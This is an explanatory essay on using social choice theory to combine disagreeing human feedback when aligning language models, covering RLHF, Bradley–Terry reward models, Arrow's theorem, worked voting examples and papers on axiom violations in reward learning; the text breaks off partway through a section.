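# The case for social choice theory as a guide to aligning AI with diverse human feedback

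## What problem arises when the people who train an AI disagree?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with people's intentions and values. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of text. That alone does not make it follow instructions or keep it from producing abuse, so developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. Many people supply those judgments, and they often disagree. Some procedure then has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single standard for the model, whether or not anyone chose that procedure deliberately.

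Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Elections are its most familiar subject. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should use this theory when the people giving feedback disagree. Their argument draws on two fields that have had little to do with each other.

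### From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip with the better behaviour. The program inferred a reward function from those picks and trained the robot to maximise it. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward for that movement by hand.

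Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each prompt, an annotator (a person whose judgments of model outputs are used in training) ranked between four and nine sampled responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, and the team trained on all of these comparisons, across about 33,000 prompts.

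The comparisons then train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect human approval. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

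The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability.

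In the last step the language model generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A model that chases the score without restraint tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, write the goal as

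$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the new model's distribution over responses, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's, KL measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the comparisons, a shortcut known as Direct Preference Optimization.

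RLHF worked well enough to be widely adopted. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the leading companies' primary strategy for making pretrained models more capable and controllable.

### Where the disagreement goes

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed only about 60 percent of the time when comparing four samples at once. Random picking would have produced 25 percent agreement, so the researchers' judgments had much in common, but they still often disagreed.

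Annotators disagree for at least two reasons. They make mistakes, because they get tired, misread a prompt or click the wrong button. They also want different things. One person may think a joke about religion is harmless while another finds it offensive, though both have read it correctly. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish between these cases. Christiano and colleagues wrote of a single "human overseer" and treated the reward as a hidden factor behind that person's judgments. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. This approach is reasonable for one contractor judging a backflip, but Ouyang and colleagues also used the Bradley–Terry model to pool the judgments of 40 people on a much wider range of tasks, some of them controversial.

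The standard account still makes this assumption. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of each item's underlying strength. Halpern and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable and conflicts between them are measurement error around one common truth.

Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 60 pick a short answer and 40 pick a long one. They might all favour the short answer on reflection but judge carelessly and choose wrongly 40 percent of the time. Or 60 might firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want long ones. The Bradley–Terry fit is identical in both cases, a score gap of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If we train a language model on that gap, and assume it started out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of the short answer are $1.5^\beta$ at the optimum that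 Halpern and colleagues derive. The model gives the short answer 60 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 88 percent with $\beta = 5$, and about 98 percent with $\beta = 10$. A large $\beta$ therefore helps if the 40 dissenting labels were mistakes, but if they were settled preferences, the model almost never gives the answer that 40 people want.

The way developers collect data makes the two situations harder to distinguish. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so there is no way to tell whether a second person would have disagreed. They also selected contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. Halpern and colleagues report that even when a comparison has several labels, many prominent projects keep only the majority label before fitting a model, which discards how the votes split.

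None of this proves that the problem affected InstructGPT much. Annotators hired without the screening test agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the screened group did. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 percent accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4 percent they reached for the annotators they were trained on. But the annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, all doing the same paid job under the same instructions, and similar people tend to make similar choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that aligning a model to the average annotator may be undesirable where people disagree. They gave the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, whose members' preferences might deserve extra weight.

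Giving everyone the same weight is as much a decision about how to combine preferences as giving some people extra weight. Conitzer and colleagues therefore regard reward modelling on diverse feedback as already a form of preference aggregation, though an opaque or flawed one.

### Writing the principles down instead

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles, the "constitution". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) developed it at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model criticised its response using a principle drawn at random from the list, then rewrote the response. It repeated this several times, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the next stage,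 that model produced pairs of responses, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these machine-made labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning much as before.

The method needs only about ten principles instead of tens of thousands of harm labels, and anyone can read them. People can still disagree about which principles to include. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Even if two people both endorse a ban on offensive answers, they may disagree about which answers are offensive, and the model applying the principle will have to favor one view.

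### Voters, alternatives and rules

In the terms of social choice theory, annotators are voters and the candidate responses to a prompt are alternatives, the options the group must choose between. An aggregation rule turns individual preferences into a collective ranking, winner, score or lottery. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule either has or lacks. For example, majority rule has the property of treating all voters equally, while counting shareholders' votes by the stock they hold does not.

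The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike and responds positively when voters change their minds. But with three alternatives, the majority's preferences can be incoherent even when every voter's ranking is coherent, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called a majority cycle. It leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others head to head.

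Condorcet and his successors mostly examined particular voting methods and looked for their faults. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, in work he began as a graduate student and published in 1951, started from the other end. He listed properties that one might want in any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, and asked which rules have them all. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

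- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, however unusual.
- Social ordering: the result must always be a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, also known as weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else wants.
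- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they place C.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least two voters and at least three alternatives. Taking a majority vote on every pair fails only social ordering, because of Condorcet's cycle. Always copying the same person's ranking fails only non-dictatorship.

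A common proof starts with a group that always gets its way and repeatedly shrinks it. Unanimity guarantees that the whole electorate is such a group. Any such group with two or more members can be split in two, and everyone's rankings can be arranged in a pattern like Condorcet's. Because the collective ranking must be consistent, it then has to match the preference of one of the two parts on some pair of alternatives, even though all other voters have the opposite preference. Independence helps extend this result to every pair, so that part always gets its way too. Repeating the step leaves a single voter who always gets their way, which is what it means to be a dictator.

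The theorem concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one thing to another. Theorists call its conditions axioms, but Arrow himself called them "value judgments". They are not self-evident, and a person may reasonably give one up.

### One electorate, three results

Rules that give up different things can part company on the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three alternatives:

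| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count scores an alternative by how many others each voter ranks below it, so here a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. A has eight first places and four second places, for 20 points. B has nine and six, for 24. C has only six first places but thirteen second places, and comes out on top with 25. The Borda ranking is C, B, A. (Under idealised conditions, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model also ranks responses by their Borda scores.)

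These ballots also show how the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A move A from last place to second, C loses two points and falls to 23. B, still on 24, now ranks above C, even though neither voter has changed their mind about B and C.

Instant runoff, which some public elections use, first eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices. C has six, against eight for A and nine for B, so C ranks last. Four of C's supporters have A as their next choice and two have B, which puts A ahead of B by 12 to 11. The ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of Borda's.

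Ranked pairs compares alternatives two at a time by majority vote. On these ballots A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The rule breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest victory, A's one-vote win over B. The remaining victories, B over C and C over A, give the ranking B, C, A.

Each alternative therefore wins under one of the three rules, although the ballots stay the same. If A, B and C were candidate answers to a prompt, the choice of rule would determine which one the training rewarded most. For this reason, Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, calls the choice of aggregation method "itself a value judgment." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that no single method seems to be best in all situations.

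The example is finely balanced, though. If just one of the four voters who rank A, B, C switched to B, A, C, the cycle would disappear. B would become the Condorcet winner, win under both instant runoff and ranked pairs, and tie with C for first place under Borda.

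## Who made the case for social choice, and what did they claim?

Conitzer and colleagues based their 2024 paper on the idea that developers ought to know which rule they are using if the choice of rule can decide which answer a model learns to give. The twelve authors, among them computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician, presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. They had put a first version online in April as *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), then changed the title for the conference to state that social choice "should guide" alignment. It is a position paper, with worked examples and proposals but no experiments or new theorems.

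### The argument

The authors don't number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who give feedback on AI systems disagree, and not only because some of them make mistakes.
2. A developer who trains one system on that feedback has to combine it somehow.
3. Standard RLHF combines it opaquely, because it treats disagreement as noise.
4. Social choice theorists have spent decades studying ways to combine conflicting preferences and judgments, and they know many of the costs and benefits of each.
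5. So developers should draw on social choice theory when they decide whom to ask, what form the feedback should take, and how to combine and use it.

The description of RLHF is hard to dispute, but whether developers should use social choice theory depends on how much of what theorists learned about elections and committees also holds for annotators and chatbots. Conitzer and colleagues accept that some of it won't. For example, theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting several times under different accounts. This property matters for a vote over the internet, but not for professors raising their hands in a meeting. Voting theorists also usually want anonymity, the equal treatment of all voters, but a developer may have good reason to give experienced annotators more weight. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether each concept is relevant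 before adopting it.

They also question whether everyone needs to share one system, since developers could build different models for different populations, just as a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up and go to two. But they warn that a government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that several AIs with competing goals might come into conflict. Even if a developer splits people up, someone has to decide who belongs in which group, a problem closely related to what voting theorists call representation.

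Much of the paper consists of questions that a developer would have to answer, such as what form feedback should take. According to the paper, feedback should be natural for people to give, reveal their values, and be usable in training. Comments in an open text box meet the first two conditions but, with the methods of 2024, not the third. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would produce feedback that is easy to give and use, but it would reveal nothing about their values. The paper also sketches changes to training, such as having a jury of annotators rank the same responses and merging their rankings with an explicit voting rule.

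Some of their questions lie outside voting theory. People can become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as researchers found when they asked about allocating kidneys. The authors ask whether a developer should correct for such effects to recover people's "true" values. They are unsure that such values exist, and they worry that someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

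### What supports the promised benefits

Conitzer and colleagues expect their approach to produce a fairer system, more accurate feedback, broader buy-in and fewer naive mistakes. Only the claim about naive mistakes gets a sustained argument. One of their examples concerns three evaluators who agree that a model should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful:

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the output? |
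|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the rule that all three accept. A developer who polled people on each question separately could run into this contradiction without noticing. A common remedy, which the paper mentions, is to consider only consistent sets of verdicts and choose the one closest to what people reported. But if closeness is measured by counting disagreements, each evaluator's own set of verdicts has four disagreements with the group, so all three tie, with one in favor of releasing the output and two in favor of withholding it. The theory reveals the contradiction and rules out inconsistent answers, but the developer still has to choose among the tied sets.

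Another example has a cleaner solution, which is to take the median rating instead of the average. Suppose one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. Honest ratings average 5. If the dissenter reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they wanted. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help. Theorists worked this out decades ago, and a developer who averages ratings out of habit gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

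The authors say much less about the other benefits. They expect a fairer system because it would take input from a broader group. But that breadth comes from recruiting different people, and a company could do that while still fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their feedback. For accuracy, they cite the literature on "epistemic democracy", the study of voting as a way to settle questions of fact, and add that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They give buy-in one sentence and no evidence. They hedge all of these claims with "likely" and "promises", and in their impact statement they say they "believe" these outcomes will follow.

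### Earlier proposals and an early sceptic

The idea was several years old by then. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wrote about self-driving cars and kidney exchanges, where software has to make choices that people consider moral. Most of their paper is about game theory and machine learning, but they suggested in passing that an AI could model several people's moral values and let the models vote, or act only on the values those people share. They also answered the worry that a machine trained on human judgments could never be more moral than humans. They argued that if individuals make idiosyncratic moral mistakes, those mistakes may cancel out when their judgments are combined.

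Mahendra Prasad made a fuller case in a 2018 book chapter, arguing that social choice is a necessary tool because people do not universally agree on ethics. Google DeepMind (2020) listed social choice as one of three approaches to aligning AI with plural values. The others were to look for moral beliefs that people around the world share, and to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and argued that the theorem sets fundamental limits on alignment.

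Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had meanwhile argued that social choice provides a weak basis for AI ethics. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020, accepted in 2017) responds to proposals that an AI should learn its ethics from society rather than from its programmers. Baum objects that society has no single aggregate view to learn. The designer must first decide whose views count (he calls this standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designer cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because they determine how the AI would find an answer.

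Baum illustrates the problem of measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her behaviour will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy. Either car could be said to follow her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. For aggregation he points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up obscenities from a vocal minority of users who repeatedly sent them to it. Counting each person once might have worked better.

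He also finds a tension between two reasons for consulting many people. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that crowds get better results than individuals. But "better" needs a standard. If the crowd supplies it, the claim that crowds get better results is circular. If it comes from somewhere else, the designer has adopted an ethical view without asking anyone. This is a serious problem for the hope that moral mistakes will cancel out when many judgments are combined. The 2024 paper mostly avoids it by limiting the promise of accuracy to "questions of truthfulness", where voters can be right or wrong about a fact.

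Baum concluded that designers should concentrate on standing, measurement and aggregation instead of debating whether to use social choice. Yet these are almost exactly the decisions that Conitzer and colleagues (2024) want the theory to inform. Baum mainly criticizes designers who hope to avoid ethics by handing it over to society, and Conitzer and colleagues do not offer a way to do that. His criticism still applies to any suggestion that the theory makes those three decisions for us. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), he later warned that people could manipulate society's values to influence the AI systems that learn from them.

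The 2024 paper urges AI researchers not to duplicate existing work, but it says little about its own predecessors. It mentions Mishra only in a one-line footnote and doesn't cite Baum, Prasad or the 2017 proposal.

### The Berkeley workshop

The paper grew out of a workshop, Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, that Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised in Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. The SC4AI website lists 27 participants, including nine of the paper's twelve authors. Prasad attended, as did Marcus Pivato, whose work the paper cites for its claim about accuracy, and Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

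Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who later co-wrote the paper, also attended the workshop. In *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that he had gone mainly to talk to some of the other guests. He had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics studied the problems he was working on, and he left "totally humbled".

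Lambert was interested in reward models, which he considered a neglected place to inspect what alignment training does. Anyone collecting feedback has to decide who labels which responses, whether to ask for scores or rankings, whether several people should label the same response, and whether every prompt should get the same number of labels. RLHF teams tended to treat these choices as details of data collection. Lambert found that "what looks like an assumption in the RLHF process" could have an entire subfield around it. He also suggested an easy first step, which was to have annotators fill out a sign-in form that records something about them so that the reward model can take it into account.

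This is one person's account, and Lambert was promoting a paper he had co-written. It fits the observation in the paper that few people had connected computational social choice, the branch that computer scientists study, with aligning modern AI. But it shows only that RLHF researchers had overlooked the theory. Lambert thought that using the theory would "probably" make models better, but he had no results yet.

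SC4AI met again at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024 and at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in May 2025. The same three organisers scheduled another meeting for Paris on 26 February 2026. The agenda for Paris had expanded well beyond annotators' disagreements to include cooperation between AI systems, oversight of AIs by other AIs, and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

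### How RLHF differs from an election

While Conitzer and colleagues were writing, two computer scientists at Berkeley were working out how well the analogy with voting holds. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also want AI researchers to use social choice theory, but they think its results need adjusting first. They draw the contrast like this:

| | Election | RLHF |
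|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed and finite list, such as the candidates | An infinite space of prompts and responses, from which annotators see samples |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate | Annotators who may not represent the public, each comparing a few responses |
| Result | A winner or a set of winners | A reward function that can score any response, including unseen ones |
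| Test | Axioms, or the benefit that voters get from the winner | How well the reward model or the trained system handles new cases |

An election that worked like RLHF would have to rate everyone who might ever stand for office, using ballots on which each voter had compared a few of the current candidates. Dai and Fleisig conclude that a developer faces two separate problems, combining people's preferences and extending them to new cases. RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on the second.

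To restate the axioms, they describe each prompt and response together as a list of numbers $a$, one for each feature of the text. Voter $i$ has a matching list $\theta_i$ of how much they care about each feature. The voter's reward is $\langle \theta_i, a \rangle$, which we get by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. A rule $f$ gives every $a$ a score. Unanimity then requires that

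$$\text{if } \langle \theta_i, a - a' \rangle > \varepsilon \text{ for every voter } i, \text{ then } f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ excludes preferences too small to matter. The axiom covers responses that no annotator has compared and voters who were never asked, so a reward model can't satisfy it just by fitting its training data.

Their version of the Condorcet criterion is more questionable. The original says that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, should win. Dai and Fleisig replace the majority with an average:

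$$\text{if } \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\langle \theta_i, a - a' \rangle\big] > \varepsilon, \text{ then } f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon.$$

They write that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but the option with the higher average can differ from the one most voters prefer. Suppose two of three voters prefer $a$ to $a'$ by 1 point each, and the third prefers $a'$ by 5. Most voters prefer $a$, but $a'$ has the higher average by 1 point. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the restated axiom requires $f$ to rank $a'$ first.

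The change also removes the main difficulty of majority voting, Condorcet's paradox, because averages can't form a cycle. Scoring every response with the average voter's weights automatically satisfies both restated axioms. But the paradox disappears only because the definition assumes information that the annotators haven't given. It assumes that one person's 5 points mean the same as another's, and a single comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much.

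Dai and Fleisig drop some axioms, such as a ban on ties, which has no clear meaning when the goal is a set of scores. They also consider strategic voting less pressing than Conitzer and colleagues do, because one annotator has little influence over a reward function that covers so many responses. They cite research on a simpler kind of machine learning, in which about 10 percent of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. That is less reassuring for a small workforce, since 10 percent of the 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT is four people.

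They think rules should be tested by more than axioms, and they give a key place to distortion. This is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare a rule delivers from limited information. They also expect the right properties to depend on the decision. Choosing how to explain a maths problem may call for a different rule from choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory, and some preferences can simply vary from user to user.

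### The case in 2026

By June 2026 there was enough research for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey, and several of them had proved some of the theorems it covers. They credit social choice theory with identifying the voting rules implicit in methods such as RLHF, exposing where those rules fail, and supplying alternatives. This case is more technical than the one Conitzer and colleagues made in 2024. The survey does not list accurate feedback or public buy-in among the theory's contributions, and its introduction emphasises making the value judgments in training "more transparent and open to mathematical comparison" rather than the fairer system that Conitzer and colleagues expected.

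The survey also names two shortcomings of classical voting theory. First, like Dai and Fleisig, it stresses that a reward model must generalise from the responses people judged to new responses, from selected prompts to new prompts, and from a sample of annotators to everyone else. Second, it argues that the trained model's behaviour is what matters in the end. A reward model can satisfy an axiom while the chatbot trained on it does not.

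Suppose a starting model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent, although every annotator prefers B. The reward model accordingly scores B one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal training multiplies the odds of B by $e$, or about 2.7, which raises B's share to only 23 percent. The model still gives the answer that nobody prefers 77 percent of the time. Training harder would fix this, but it would also leave sizeable minorities unrepresented on other questions.

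## Does standard reward learning break basic voting axioms?

Axioms describe voting rules, so we can check reward learning against them only once we know which rule it follows. Theorists know exactly which rule the standard method follows, but only under idealised conditions.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to annotators' preferences over a pool of responses to one prompt ranks the responses by Borda score, which here is the chance that a random annotator prefers a given response to a random one from the pool. This holds when the developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair and can give each response whatever score fits best, independently of the others.

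Halpern and colleagues prove this in a few lines. At the best-fitting scores, moving one score up or down can't improve the fit, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a random response from the pool. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. All responses face the same pool, so the predicted win rate depends only on $r(y)$ and rises with it. One response therefore gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. The trained language model inherits this order in a limited sense: at the optimum, responses with higher Borda scores gain more relative to their starting probabilities.

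Ernst Zermelo had the equation in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the Borda result to RLHF. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. If annotators have different values, or a dataset merges labels collected under different instructions, the developer ends up with a Borda count without having chosen one.

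Standard reward learning can violate basic voting axioms, though whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from a voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to these preferences would score red highest, even though a majority put blue first. This violates majority consistency, the axiom that an alternative wins if a majority ranks it first. It also violates the Condorcet criterion, because blue beats both other colours head to head.

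A developer could defend this result by pointing out that nobody puts red last, while two people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises over responses that split people. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland responses for the same reason.

Green's role is harder to defend. Nobody wants green, but if we remove it, blue beats red by three votes to two. The three people who favour blue could also make blue win by claiming to prefer green to red. Red would then fall to 4 points, green would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

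Keeping only the majority label for each comparison, which looks like routine data cleaning, changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests and comes first. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count put C first, but Copeland gives a three-way tie because each alternative wins one contest and loses one.

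### Does one label per comparison solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF performs so well in practice if it violates almost all the fundamental axioms. They argue that it satisfies some of them under conditions common in practice. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) summarise the result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This condition is realistic, since OpenAI collected most of its InstructGPT comparisons this way.

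The Copeland rule may explain why the condition helps. With one label per pair, the data have the same form as data already reduced to majority labels. The fitted rewards then agree with those labels whenever the labels form a consistent ranking.

But one person's label may not match the majority's view. Suppose that, for each pair of colours, we ask one of the five people at random. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two 60 percent of the time. Blue therefore wins both of its contests in 36 percent of the datasets we might collect, while red wins both in 40 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle and the three colours tie. Red still comes first more often than blue. If this is the right way to understand the result, it guarantees only that the reward model follows the majority of the recorded labels, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that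 it follows the majority of the annotators.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Unanimity is a much weaker requirement than majority consistency, and every standard voting rule meets it. The Borda count meets it because, if everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to that response, so A must have the higher win rate.

That argument assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models score every response with the same parameters so that they can also score new ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied how this affects the axioms in the simplest case. Like Dai and Fleisig, they describe each response by a list of features and each voter by a private set of weights on those features. The reward model also weights these features, but the developer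 has to find a single set of weights for everyone. This is roughly like freezing a language model's internal representation of text and training only a final layer on top.

Ge and colleagues prove that even when the developer knows every voter's full ranking, the best-fitting weights can reverse a preference that all voters share. The theorem covers a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their proof builds a counterexample with six responses, and here is a version with specific numbers:

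| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose 60 percent of annotators give both features equal weight, so they rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other 40 percent care only about having as little of feature 1 as possible, so they rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The two groups disagree on every pair except C and C′, where everyone prefers C′. The Bradley–Terry fit gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.26 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.02. C scores 0 and C′ scores about −0.002, so the reward model ranks C above C′.

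Twelve of the fifteen possible comparisons are between different letters, and the annotators split 60 to 40 on each. The loss for those twelve is lowest when the As outscore the Bs by about as much as the Bs outscore the Cs. Feature 1 can produce these gaps alone, because it falls by about 1 from the As to the Bs and again from the Bs to the Cs. Feature 2 would widen only the gap between the Bs and the Cs, so it gets almost no weight. Yet feature 2 is the only reason the larger group prefers C′ to C. Getting that pair wrong adds very little to the loss, because the two responses are so similar that no reasonable weights would give them very different scores.

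*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen with a single annotator if the size of the weights is limited. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences then largely determine how the weight is divided among features, and a preference that depends on a small difference in some other feature can be reversed. When annotators disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because large score gaps increase the loss whenever some annotators favour each side, and this keeps the weights small.

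The counterexample is less alarming than the theorem sounds. A gap of 0.002 means the reward model rates the two responses as practically equal, and training a language model on it would hardly change how often either one appears. In both papers' proofs, the two responses that everyone ranks the same way have nearly identical features. Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, which excludes preferences smaller than a chosen margin, would not count this case as a violation if the margin were above 0.01. The failure matters more if responses with nearly identical features can still differ in a way that people care about, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens.

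Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity axiom is more relevant to training based on written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. If there are only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often beat another on all of them. A reward model that violates unanimity could score the worse response higher.

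### A rule that keeps both axioms

Ge and colleagues also test pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. In the six-response example, the larger group is a majority by itself, so the rule should return that group's ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit reverses C and C′, so it violates this axiom too.

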